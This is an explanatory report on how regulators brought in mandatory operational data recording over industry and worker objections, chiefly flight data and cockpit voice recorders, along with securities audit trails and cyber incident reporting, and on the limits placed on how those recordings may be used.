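# How regulators overcame industry resistance to mandatory operational data recording

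## Recorders, incident reports and the objections they met

Operational data are the records that a system or its operator makes during ordinary use, such as an aircraft's speed, a truck's location, the voices in a cockpit or the orders a stockbroker sends to an exchange. Over the past eighty years governments have made many of these records compulsory, mostly to help investigators work out why an aircraft crashed or a share price collapsed. In the United States the practice began with aviation. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, drafted a rule calling for a recording device for accident investigators. Governments later imposed, or tried to impose, similar requirements on ships, trucks, cars, securities markets, computer networks and artificial intelligence. Almost every attempt met resistance, but who resisted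 and why varied considerably by industry.

### Recording, reporting and sharing

Debates over these rules often conflate the duties to record data, report an event, and share the records, though each can exist without the others.

A recorder mandate is a legal duty to fit a device or keep a log, but it need not require anyone to share the record. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi 2006), a history by a specialist at the US accident investigation agency, describes tape recorders that held 30 minutes of cockpit sound or 25 hours of flight data and then taped over the oldest material, so the recording of an uneventful flight was eventually erased. Such rules therefore depend on a retention period, the time a firm must keep a record before erasing it, which can be half an hour or several years.

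An incident report is an account of a specified event that an operator sends to an authority or a third party. A person can write one from memory, without a recorder. The reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk at which a report becomes compulsory, determines which events must be reported. A threshold of actual injury leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In US aviation, the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System fills that gap by accepting accounts of hazardous situations from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

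Making reports compulsory seems to greatly increase how many are filed. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites a comparison of two hospital schemes. New York State's mandatory system logged 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the voluntary system of the Joint Commission, a body that accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap arose because the Joint Commission asked only about events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference. Differing definitions also make figures hard to combine. More than half the states require hospitals to report serious events, but many have altered the standard list, so nobody can safely add their totals together.

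The duty to share goes further, because the records leave the firm. US securities markets have moved from sharing on request to sharing routinely. According to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, brokers for decades answered questionnaires on blue paper whenever the SEC wanted to know about particular trades. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s. Firms now routinely send their order records to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body maintain jointly. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

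Once a government office holds a record, a public records law may let anyone request it. The federal law in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Requesters need not give a reason and can sue if the agency refuses. FOIA covers the records of federal agencies but not those of private companies, so the public normally can't use it to obtain a log on a firm's own server. If an agency obtains a copy, the public can request that copy, unless an exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, protects it. This is one reason a firm that records willingly may still fight hard against sharing. It also explains the appeal of a trusted third party, separate from both the enforcer and the operator, that holds or analyses the data in their place.

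### Who asks and who resists

Accident investigators and regulators both want the data, but they have different powers. An investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), looks for causes and recommends changes but cannot compel anyone to adopt them. A regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for airlines or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars, can write binding rules but must defend what they cost. The two have clashed for decades. Grossi recounts that the NTSB and its predecessor spent thirty years asking for better flight recorders, and that the FAA repeatedly gave cost as its main reason for declining.

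The firm, its workers and its customers are on the other side. The firm usually pays for the equipment, but it can also profit from the data. Airlines fitted a second device, the quick access recorder, although no law required it, because it helped with maintenance and operations. Most early models captured far more measurements than the compulsory recorder. Airlines evidently did not object to recording itself.

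Workers are in a less comfortable position because, unlike a record of engine thrust, a recording of their conversations or a log of their hours is about them. They may lose a job or a licence over it, and they see little direct benefit. The strongest objections to voice recorders therefore came from pilots, and independent truck drivers went to court over electronic logs. Many drivers own their trucks, so they both paid for the devices and were monitored by them.

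Some records also include customers, who seldom have an organisation to speak for them, and firms often make the privacy argument on their behalf. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* lists privacy and data risks alongside cost overruns and poor governance. SIFMA, the trade association for US brokers, also wants the SEC to pay for the audit trail out of its own budget, which would spare the industry its present fees. The privacy concern can be sound despite this financial interest, and the SEC eventually acted on it.

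### How an American mandate comes into force

An agency can regulate only where a statute gives it power. An accident, a petition, a lawsuit or a recommendation from investigators may prompt it to start work. Sometimes it first publishes a general request for views, as the SEC did in April 2026 when it asked whether to change the audit trail.

The formal process starts when the agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal authority for acting in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. If the rule is "significant", a White House unit, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews it before publication and again before it becomes final. When a rule would make the public supply information to the government, as recording and reporting rules do, the agency must also estimate the paperwork and get that office's permission, as the Office of the Federal Register's *A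 Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains.

Anyone may then comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency may not decide by counting comments for and against. It must base its decision on the whole record, including data and expert opinion, and answer the major criticisms. A persuasive objection can lead it to narrow the rule, drop it or propose a new version.

The requirement to weigh costs against benefits comes mostly from the president. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs rulemaking, does not explicitly require this (Congressional Research Service, 2022), but Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), an agency must analyse any economically significant rule and make sure that the benefits justify the costs, and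 President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule" for new regulations. This comparison is awkward for recorders because the price of a device is easy to find, but its benefit consists of accidents that investigators may later help to prevent.

The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule, but firms may have years to comply. Congress can cancel the rule by passing a resolution that the president signs, or it can deny the agency money to enforce it.

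Opponents who fail to stop a rule can challenge it in court. A judge may strike it down because the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its legal authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Objectors fit their complaints to these grounds. A firm that thinks a device is too expensive will attack the agency's reasoning as arbitrary, and a worker who feels watched will invoke the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

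Congress can order a rule outright, though argument over its terms can continue for years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require operators of essential services to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the change, after years of voluntary reporting, to concern over major attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less burden, and the agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025. The final text reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While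 CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Some mandates bypass this procedure. In 1996 the SEC settled an enforcement case against the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the settlement required that body to build an audit trail of orders for Nasdaq shares. In 2021 NHTSA used its investigative powers to order makers and operators of cars with automated driving or driver assistance to report crashes. Dixon and Frase note that the agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. An investigation takes much more work than a report, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the agency clearly learned of many more crashes because of the order.

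Repealing or amending a rule takes the same steps as making one. The SEC adopted its audit trail rule in 2012, approved the exchanges' plan in 2016 and was told in July 2024 that the system was complete. In November 2026 it proposed to take the system over from the exchanges and fund it through Congress, with comments due by January 25, 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Brokers would still have to supply substantially the same data.

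### Five recurring objections

Cost is the oldest objection, and it covers two complaints. The first is that no adequate device exists. The Civil Aeronautics Board withdrew flight recorder rules in 1944 and again in 1948 because no suitable machine existed, and a lasting rule came only in 1957. This complaint ends once someone builds the equipment. The second, that the equipment works but costs more than it is worth, returns with every upgrade and is sometimes justified. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. Trading volumes then grew far beyond the forecast, and the exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget was still about $156 million.

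People whose conduct or identity is in the record object to it as surveillance. One answer is de-identification, which means removing the details that would show whom a record concerns, or making them less precise. The drawback is that regulators sometimes need those details. The SEC let the exchanges stop collecting investors' social security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in 2025, and its staff still rely on older systems to get such information.

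Firms also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and they ask the government to keep certain commercial data from the public as confidential business information. But the details a competitor would most like to see, such as how a product behaved just before it failed, may be the same ones that outside safety researchers need. Agencies can encourage reports by offering protection in advance. For example, CISA can shield from disclosure the incident information that firms volunteer under one of its programmes.

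Opponents also fear that the data will be used to punish or to sue. An incident report can amount to a written admission, and a recording can be the best evidence in a damages claim. The usual remedy is a use restriction, which bars data collected for one purpose, such as accident investigation, from being used for another, such as discipline. Supporters argue that people speak and report more freely under this protection. Critics reply that it can withhold evidence from an injured passenger or keep a dangerous operator at work. Both effects are real, and rule-writers have had to weigh one against the other.

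The last objection is that the agency lacks legal authority to issue the rule, whatever its merits. This objection has grown stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves and need not defer to the agency's reading. An explicit instruction from Congress is the surest answer, so a statute like the cyber reporting law is valuable despite its slow progress.

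### The main regimes in outline

The table below gives the year each duty first applied to firms, often well after the rule was made. The ship rule comes from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. The other rules are American unless noted.

| Regime | What firms record or report | First year in force | Main objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration; later cockpit sound | 1958 | Airlines over cost, pilots over voice |
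| Ships | Position, speed, heading, radar and bridge sound | 2002 | Owners of existing cargo ships |
| Trucks | Driving hours, mileage, engine use and location, by electronic device | 2017 | Independent drivers |
| Cars | Speed, braking and other readings around a crash | 2012, for recorders that makers chose to fit | Privacy advocates |
| Securities trading | Each order, from receipt to trade or cancellation | 2020 for brokers | Brokers |
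| Cyber incidents | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | Not in force as of November 2026 | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| AI | Rule violations (China); critical safety incidents (California) | 2022 (China); 2026 (California) | Developers' trade associations, in California |

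## Flight data recorders and the objection of cost

American airlines raised both kinds of cost complaint against the flight data recorder, the crash-resistant device that tracks an aircraft's speed, height and movements. Once a reliable recorder existed, the dispute shifted to how many aircraft should carry one, how much it should measure and how soon airlines should have to comply. Regulators settled most of these later disputes by narrowing the requirement or allowing more time.

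### The rules of 1941 and 1947

The earliest recording duty dates from the spring of 1941. *Scheduled Air Carrier Rules (Interstate)* (1941) barred aircraft heavier than 10,000 pounds from carrying passengers on scheduled flights after January 1, 1942 without a device that recorded altitude and radio transmitter use and protected the record in an accident. The United States entered the Second World War weeks before the deadline, and the Civil Aeronautics Board postponed it three times, as Grossi notes. By February 1944 the Board's *Scheduled Air Carrier Rules* (1944) gave the date as November 1, 1943, so the duty seems to have formally applied for some months before the Board repealed it that June.

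The Board later gave two slightly different explanations for the repeal. In 1947 it blamed shortages of material. In 1957 it wrote that wartime procurement and transport problems had made it hard for airlines to maintain the devices properly, which suggests that at least some airlines had installed recorders but could not keep them working.

In September 1947 the Civil Aeronautics Board tried again, believing that recorders had come onto the market. Its *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) dropped the radio requirement and instead called for recording altitude and vertical acceleration. Airlines had until June 30, 1948, to comply. They had to shield the recorder from jarring and fire and mount it as far back in the fuselage as practicable.

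The Civil Aeronautics Board began narrowing the requirement before it took effect, exempting aircraft under 10,000 pounds in March 1948. Its reasons, given in *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1948), were partly economic, since a recorder would take up a larger share of a small aircraft's useful load. The Board also argued that the airframe would not protect the recorder in a severe crash, and that most of these aircraft flew short daytime trips at low altitude, so the record would add little to an investigation.

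On June 30, the day of the deadline, the Board withdrew the requirement for the larger aircraft too. According to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operation* (1948), there were too few recorders available and too little was known about their reliability. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, agreed to test the available instruments on various aircraft and send the Board periodic reports. The Board intended to set a new date after this trial. It did not give price as a reason for either withdrawal.

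### What had changed by 1957

The flight data recorders of the late 1940s had little success. Invention & Technology's *Black Box* describes a General Electric design that sent readings by wire from the aircraft's instruments to the tail, where a stylus cut them into lacquered paper. Another company, Frederic Flader, planned to use magnetic tape, but its recorder never flew.

The breakthrough came from General Mills, a food company that had built precision equipment for the military during the war and kept its engineering division. In 1951 it hired James J. Ryan, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Minnesota. Ryan's recorder weighed ten pounds and contained its own measuring instruments. Three styli scratched airspeed, altitude and vertical acceleration onto a moving strip of aluminium foil while another marked the time. The recorder used no ink that could freeze or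 clog, and it could run for 300 hours without service. General Mills sold the design to Lockheed, and the recorder had no competitor for several years.

The Board reopened the question in November 1955, after learning of a suitable instrument. It offered two options: recorders on all large airliners, or only on those approved to fly above 25,000 feet. Few respondents discussed the choice, because they either wanted recorders in general use or did not want them at all.

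Supporters believed recorders might have been of some value in about a quarter of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents thought the share was very small and estimated that buying and maintaining the devices and stocking spares would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years. They also argued that the Board should wait for better evidence about the one recorder on the market, since two of the Board's earlier rules had failed because the equipment was unreliable.

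The Civil Aeronautics Board decided that the recorder was reliable enough, but in *Flight Recorders* (1957) it agreed that the cost did not justify recorders across the whole fleet. Smaller airliners earned too little, and the industry already knew well how they behaved. The Board instead required recorders on aircraft that flew above 25,000 feet, chiefly the jets then about to enter service. These would meet speeds and pressures with which civil aviation had little experience. They also cost more and had more seats, so a recorder would add proportionately less to an airline's expenses. The altitude limit probably also spared airlines from refitting many aircraft they already owned.

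The rule gave airlines until July 15, 1958 to start recording time, airspeed, altitude, vertical acceleration and heading. Ryan's recorder needed only a modification to add heading. If a recorder broke down, the aircraft could continue to the next place where mechanics could repair or replace the recorder. This was a useful concession given what had happened to the wartime rule.

The rule also created a market for recorders. Waste King, a Californian maker of garbage disposals, entered it with an engineer who had never seen Lockheed's recorder and worked from the published specifications. Early recorders had to withstand a shock of only 100 g, or a hundred times the force of gravity, and airlines often mounted them near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed many records. In the mid-1960s the government raised the requirement to 1,000 g, and recorders moved to the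 tail.

In July 1960 the Federal Aviation Agency's *Installation of Flight Recorders on Turbine-powered Airplanes* removed the altitude limit for large jets and turboprops, though not for piston aircraft. Airlines objected mainly to the proposed deadline of September 1, because they would have to take aircraft out of service to meet it. Some also wanted time to consider recorders that captured more data, which would help with maintenance. Some manufacturers confirmed that they could not deliver recorders by September. The agency moved the deadline to November 1 and allowed extensions up to May 1961 for airlines that could document the problem and show what they were doing about it. It refused to exempt the Fairchild F-27, a turboprop that some airlines used on short, low routes, because it could also fly fast and meet the same atmospheric forces.

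### Thirty years of foil

The standard then barely changed until the late 1980s. A 1972 rule required digital recorders that tracked more quantities, known as parameters. But Grossi points out that it covered only aircraft types that the government had first approved after September 1969, such as the Boeing 747. Because the exemption depended on when the design was approved, airlines could keep buying new Boeing 727s, 737s and DC-9s with recorders that met the 1957 rule for as long as those older designs stayed in production.

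Foil moved through the recorder at about six inches an hour, so a whole accident could occupy a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Foil was also less dependable than its makers had hoped. The papers of an advisory committee, collected with the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; New Task* (1995), include a review of accidents and incidents between January 1983 and February 1986, in which 37 recorders, or 48 per cent, had at least one faulty parameter beforehand. Invention & Technology reports that only 8 per cent were unreadable from 1959 to 1973, but the two figures are not comparable because a recorder with one dead trace can still be readable. Even so, a half-working recorder was often of little use because it had only five traces to begin with. The FAA conceded that investigators had put many accidents down to pilot error because they could identify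 no other explanation.

The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987) required digital recorders on older designs. Airlines had to replace foil recorders by May 1989 and record 11 parameters by May 1994. A 1988 rule required 28 parameters on airliners with 20 or more seats built after October 11, 1991.

The airlines then contested the 1994 compliance date. A separate noise rule was pushing them to quieten or retire their louder aircraft, and the Air Transport Association saw little point in paying for new recorders on aircraft that would soon leave the fleet. The FAA rejected the association's first petition in 1991 because the noise rule did not force anyone to retire an aircraft. In January 1993 it let members fly certain louder aircraft with recorders that captured six parameters until the aircraft were retired or until the end of 1998, whichever came first. The association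 asked for wider relief that November. The FAA's *Extension of Compliance Date for Installation of Digital Flight Data Recorders* (1994) gave the louder aircraft one more year, and nobody reported trouble meeting the new date.

### The 1997 upgrade

On March 3, 1991, a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. On September 8, 1994, a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. The NTSB could not determine why. The United recorder tracked five parameters. USAir had already added the six that the 1987 rule required, but none of them showed the position of the cockpit controls, the rudder or the other control surfaces.

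In earlier decades, investigators had mostly dealt with wind shear, runway overruns and flights into terrain, so the official list of required measurements concentrated on speed, height and acceleration. To explain a sudden roll, they also needed to know what the pilot did with the rudder pedals and what the rudder did, because the NTSB had found that in some failures a control surface could move without the pilot's command.

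Another crash, that of an ATR-72 turboprop carrying 68 people near Roselawn, Indiana, on October 31, 1994, showed how much a more detailed record could help investigators. The aircraft's recorder held 98 parameters, and the NTSB identified the key events within hours of receiving it and made safety recommendations within days. Meanwhile, investigators looking into 28 incidents of unexpected rolls or rudder movements in American 737s had little evidence beyond the crews' memories. The rules required only the five basic parameters on 737s built before May 1989, which made up 79 per cent of those registered in the US.

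In February 1995 the NTSB asked the FAA to require upgraded flight data recorders on every 737 by the end of that year and on most other airliners by January 1998. The FAA agreed on the data to be recorded but not on the deadlines. It replied that rushing the 737s would ground many aircraft and might force airlines to refit them twice, because a wider rule was coming. It set up a working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots and its own staff, with the NTSB advising. After five months the group still disagreed about which parameters to record, whether to include aircraft with 10 to 19 seats, and the cost figures.

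The FAA went ahead alone and proposed a four-year deadline in July 1996, after concluding that a two-year deadline would be nearly impossible to meet. According to FlightGlobal, the upgrade could affect more than 4,000 aircraft, including 1,000 737s. The NTSB chairman's *Statement by Jim Hall Regarding the Federal Aviation Administration's Proposed Rule* criticized the "protracted timeline" and the FAA's failure to act on the 737s immediately.

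Companies raised detailed objections to the cost. The manufacturer ATR estimated that redesign would cost American operators $109,000 per aircraft in parts and labour, excluding time out of service. Estimates for a sensor to measure sideways acceleration ranged from about $2,000 to modify an old unit to $3,000 for a new one. Piedmont Airlines saw no benefit that justified a costly refit and wanted to limit the requirement to 17 recorded parameters. Fairchild, which built small airliners, argued that no aircraft in the 10-to-19-seat class had ever had an unexplained accident, and that the money would improve safety more if spent elsewhere.

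In *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), the FAA acknowledged that the equipment was expensive and might bring no immediate safety benefit. It still rejected most complaints on these grounds, sometimes after checking them. When Airborne Express warned that it might have to replace the recorders on 70 per cent of its fleet, the FAA cited the recorder's manufacturer, which had found that the existing model would be adequate if the airline dropped an optional parameter. The FAA did exempt the Twin Otter, a small aircraft designed without provision for a recorder. It later exempted more models because of the cost of refitting them (FAA, 2003).

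The main answer to cost was the schedule, which asked least of old aircraft and most of those not yet built:

| When the aircraft was built | Minimum parameters | When the duty applied |
|---|---|---|
| By October 11, 1991 | 18 to 22, depending on its equipment | By August 2001 |
| After that, up to August 18, 2000 | 34 | By August 2001 |
| After August 18, 2000 | 57 | From new |
| After August 18, 2002 | 88 | From new |

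Airlines had to refit existing aircraft at the first heavy maintenance check after August 18, 1999, when mechanics would have the structure open anyway. Southwest Airlines wanted only a final deadline, but the FAA feared that everyone would wait until the last minute and overwhelm the suppliers. Manufacturers had five years to prepare to record 88 parameters, whereas in 1947 the Board had allowed nine months for a device that hardly existed. Embraer objected that some of the sensors and recorders needed for the 88 parameters were not ready, but the FAA expected industry to solve the remaining problems in time.

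### Whether crashes forced the changes

Crashes mattered, but not every one of these rules was simply a response to a disaster. Accidents in the early 1940s prompted the original rule, and Grossi links the reforms of 1987 and 1988 to a series of prominent accidents earlier in that decade. But in the 1940s there was still no working recorder, and both rules of that decade failed. In 1957 the Board cited the arrival of a usable instrument and of high-altitude aircraft, and did not mention a particular crash.

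The 1990s support the claim better, but the evidence is still mixed. The Colorado Springs crash did not bring an upgrade by itself, and 22 months later the FAA was relaxing the existing deadline for older aircraft. The second unexplained 737 crash led to recommendations within six months, but the FAA refused the urgent refit because it would ground aircraft and be expensive. Besides citing the crashes, the NTSB pointed out that many recorders, even on older aircraft, had unused capacity for more data. The crashes seem to have been necessary for the 1997 rule, but it also took a schedule that airlines could meet.

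Later rulemaking on the 737 supports this reading. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (1999) proposed still more parameters for every 737, and the final draft went to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in June 2001. In a September letter, OMB (2001) questioned whether the extra parameters were cost-effective. The FAA did not issue a revised proposal until 2006. By then it had ordered major changes to the 737's rudder system, which weakened the case for monitoring the old one, so OMB's doubts were not the only reason the rule shrank. The FAA's 2008 rule, published under the same title, came fourteen years after the Pittsburgh crash and covered only aircraft built after August 18, 2000.

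The cost objection still prevails for smaller aircraft. The Air Current reports that the obstacle is the cost-benefit analysis that federal agencies must perform. In 2013 the FAA told the NTSB that it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved" by the additional data. Cost has been less of an issue in the debate over cockpit video on airliners, where pilots' unions are the main opponents.

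## Cockpit voice recorders and limits on how recordings may be used

Pilots raised similar objections to the cockpit voice recorder. It records the crew's conversation along with radio calls, warning tones and engine noise, so investigators can learn what the pilots noticed and when, and how they decided what to do. It also records mistakes and private remarks, and it usually belongs to the pilots' employer. Pilots accepted it on the understanding that only accident investigators would use the recordings. American law never fully guaranteed this, and unions, legislators and courts have argued ever since over who else may listen.

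### David Warren's two-minute loop

In 1953 the Australian government called experts to Melbourne to discuss why the Comet, the first jet airliner, kept crashing. Speakers offered dozens of theories, but the wreckage could not show which was right. One of the experts was David Warren, a fuel chemist at the government's Aeronautical Research Laboratories. He had recently seen a pocket wire recorder at a trade exhibition, and it occurred to him that a similar machine in the cockpit might preserve a crew's last words. *The ARL ‘Black Box’ Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001) draws on the laboratory's files and on interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

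Warren described the device in a memo in April 1954. A loop of steel wire would pass an erasing head and then a recording head about every two minutes, so it would always hold roughly the last two minutes of talk. A crash would stop it automatically. Warren expected crews to dislike the idea, so he pointed out that taxiing in after a normal flight would erase everything said in the air. A year later he used the same reasoning against a rival device that took photographs at intervals. He thought an "all-seeing eye" that recorded every slight error for later criticism would have a bad psychological effect on pilots.

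The laboratory sent the memo to aircraft makers, regulators and research bodies, and then to a longer list that included all the Australian airlines, but nobody replied. A Commonwealth research council discussed the memo in 1955 and decided to do nothing because of "practical difficulties". John Bibo, an airline manager who attended, recalled that metal fatigue was the urgent problem at the time and that the recorder was "a solution looking for a problem". The Australian air force, whose scientific adviser joked that the recorder would yield "more expletives than explanations", turned it down in 1958.

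Australian journalists later blamed the Department of Civil Aviation, which wrote in a 1958 letter that the device had "little immediate use in civil aircraft". Sear points out that the letter's next paragraph offered to arrange trials, though not to pay for development. Peter Langford, who wrote the letter, explained that the department had once required equipment that failed, at great expense to the airlines. He said it would not require new equipment again until somebody had a working product to sell, a lesson American regulators had learned in the 1940s.

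The department changed its position because of a crash in June 1960, when a Fokker Friendship went into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard. The inquiry could not find the cause, and its chairman recommended further work on a flight recorder. B. I. Crofts, spokesman for the pilots' union, the Australian Federation of Airline Pilots, told newspapers that members would object to a recorder used as "a spy flying alongside the pilot".

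In March 1961 the aviation minister announced that airliners would have to carry recorders by January 1963, each with a device to erase the cockpit conversation at the end of a successful flight. Crofts then said that the union favoured the principle. According to Sear, Australia was the first country to make voice recorders compulsory, although its airlines bought an American model rather than Warren's.

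### What American pilots asked for in 1963

The American rule followed soon afterwards. When the government proposed it in 1963, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the union that represents most US airline pilots, feared that airlines would use the recordings for discipline and that the Federal Aviation Agency would use them to take away licences. The union asked for a ban on releasing the recordings to the public and on using them for anything except accident investigation.

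ALPA got only part of what it wanted. The final rule barred the regulator from using recordings in enforcement cases but did not limit discipline by employers. ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) reports that Jim Johnson, who managed the union's legal department, gave this account at an NTSB hearing that year. Johnson was arguing against cameras, but there is little reason to doubt his account because much of it describes what the union failed to get.

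The recorders' design also gave pilots some protection. The models that airlines adopted in 1966 held only 30 minutes of sound, and many let crews erase the recording on the ground after a safe landing. An airline that wanted to listen to an ordinary flight would therefore usually have found very little of the recording left.

The rule did not address public release, which soon became a problem because the Freedom of Information Act covered tapes that federal investigators held. In 1982, ALPA helped secure amendments that shielded recordings from requests under that law and delayed release of the relevant parts of a transcript until the public hearing or 60 days after the accident.

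The amendments did not keep recordings off the air. In 1988 Delta Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth, and the evening news played the cockpit tape. Pilots were furious, and ALPA went back to Congress to ask for a complete ban on the use of recordings by litigants and in any action against the pilots involved. Congress refused. Johnson explained that such a restrictive bill had practical political problems and that withholding the evidence might deny someone a fair trial. The law Congress passed in 1990 lets litigants obtain a recording in limited circumstances, and it is still the core of the American protections.

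### Who may use a recording today

The oldest protection restricts the FAA. Under 14 CFR 121.359, the regulation on airliners' voice recorders, the agency may not use a recording to impose a civil penalty or to suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. Parallel rules cover charter and private aircraft. These rules do not restrict airlines. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the agency has no control over what owners do with a recording once it has returned the recorder.

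Pilots have partly filled that gap by negotiation. In 2004 many of ALPA's contracts with airlines limited the use of recordings for discipline, but some did not, and many pilots had no union contract at all.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 appears to have closed the gap, at least for airliners. According to a summary by House Transportation Committee Democrats, it bars both the FAA and airlines from using recordings for licence action, civil penalties or discipline against flight crew. ALPA wanted such a ban from the regulator in 1963. But the FAA wrote in February 2026 that operators' use of recordings was "outside FAA's jurisdiction", so it is unclear who would enforce the ban against an airline.

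The same section of the Act requires the FAA to write a data protection rule by May 2027. The rule must allow only federal agencies and foreign accident investigators to use the recordings, and only for accident, incident and criminal investigations. ALPA had wanted criminal investigations excluded.

A separate statute, Section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, governs the NTSB, which normally takes the recorder after an accident. The statute forbids the agency to release any of the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it decides are relevant.

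The statute also requires the NTSB to release the transcript at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it puts most of the other factual reports in the public file. Readers therefore get the crew's words together with the technical evidence, which should make it harder to blame the pilots because of one remark. The NTSB can still refer to a recording at any time to explain a safety recommendation.

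Lawsuits raise a harder problem because an injured passenger may need the recording. Section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code generally prevents a party from obtaining the audio, or any unpublished part of the transcript, through discovery, the process by which each side collects evidence. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the material in private, but only if the judge finds that the published transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial and that the recording would supply what is missing.

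When a judge lets a party obtain a cockpit voice recording for a lawsuit, the judge must limit its use to that case and to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. A party can get the unpublished transcript only when the recording is unavailable. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

This seems a reasonable compromise between the two interests, though it gave pilots less than they had asked for. ALPA complained in 2004 that nothing prevented the use of recordings against pilots in criminal cases. American law also has no force abroad. Johnson cited the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, where the law did not stop the media from obtaining a recording.

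### Police and airlines seek the tapes

Some of the sharpest disputes arose when police wanted cockpit recordings. In February 1983 a man hijacked a Trans Australia Airlines jet between Perth and Melbourne. Police wanted the tape to match the hijacker's voice and prove he had been in the cockpit. The airline refused to hand it over, and the police seized it under a search warrant.

The pilots were not suspects, but their union treated the seizure as a threat to all pilots. It authorised its president to tell every Australian pilot to switch off the recorder if anyone managed to read the tape. The union's threat was serious because a crew can disable a recorder by cutting its power. The police could not decode the tape.

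In 1984 the Australian parliament wrote into law an informal agreement that had existed with the union since 1975. The law barred prosecutors from using recordings as evidence in criminal cases against crew members, and barred employers from using them for discipline. American pilots got a statutory ban on the disciplinary use of recordings forty years later.

New Zealand had no such law when an Ansett New Zealand Dash 8 crashed near Palmerston North in June 1995, killing four people and seriously injuring others. Police considering a prosecution asked for the cockpit recording, but the Transport Accident Investigation Commission declined to release it. The commission relied on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty governing international aviation, which protects such recordings. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held that the treaty's protections were not part of New Zealand law, and the police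 then obtained the recording with a search warrant.

Pilots' organisations around the world protested, and ALPA and the international pilots' federation intervened in support of the New Zealand pilots. In 1999 parliament voted to stop prosecutors from using cockpit recordings as evidence, though they could still charge pilots and prove the case by other means. Scoop's *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move* quotes ALPA's president, Duane Woerth, welcoming the vote. He said all parties had understood "from the very beginning" that recordings were exclusively for accident investigation. Pilots may have understood it that way, but the American rule of the 1960s did not include that limit, even though ALPA had asked for exactly that wording. In New Zealand, a treaty obligation also proved unreliable until parliament wrote it into domestic law.

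In the United States, the next challenge came on February 26, 2010, when Senator Jim DeMint of South Carolina introduced a bill to let airlines make limited use of voice and flight data recordings to improve safety. The day before, a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing prompted by the 2009 Colgan Air crash, which killed 50 people. Presumably the idea was that airlines could spot and correct poor cockpit conduct before it led to an accident.

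ALPA replied that managers would judge conversations out of context and use them for discipline. It also warned of a "chilling effect" and said monitoring might distract pilots, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. The bill never became law.

Airlines already examined flight data routinely, so DeMint's idea was not outlandish. Unlike airspeed readings, however, voice recordings depend on what pilots choose to say, and pilots can easily stop voicing doubts if they think a manager might listen later. If recording discouraged them from speaking up, flying would be less safe and investigators would have less to hear.

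### Cameras in the cockpit

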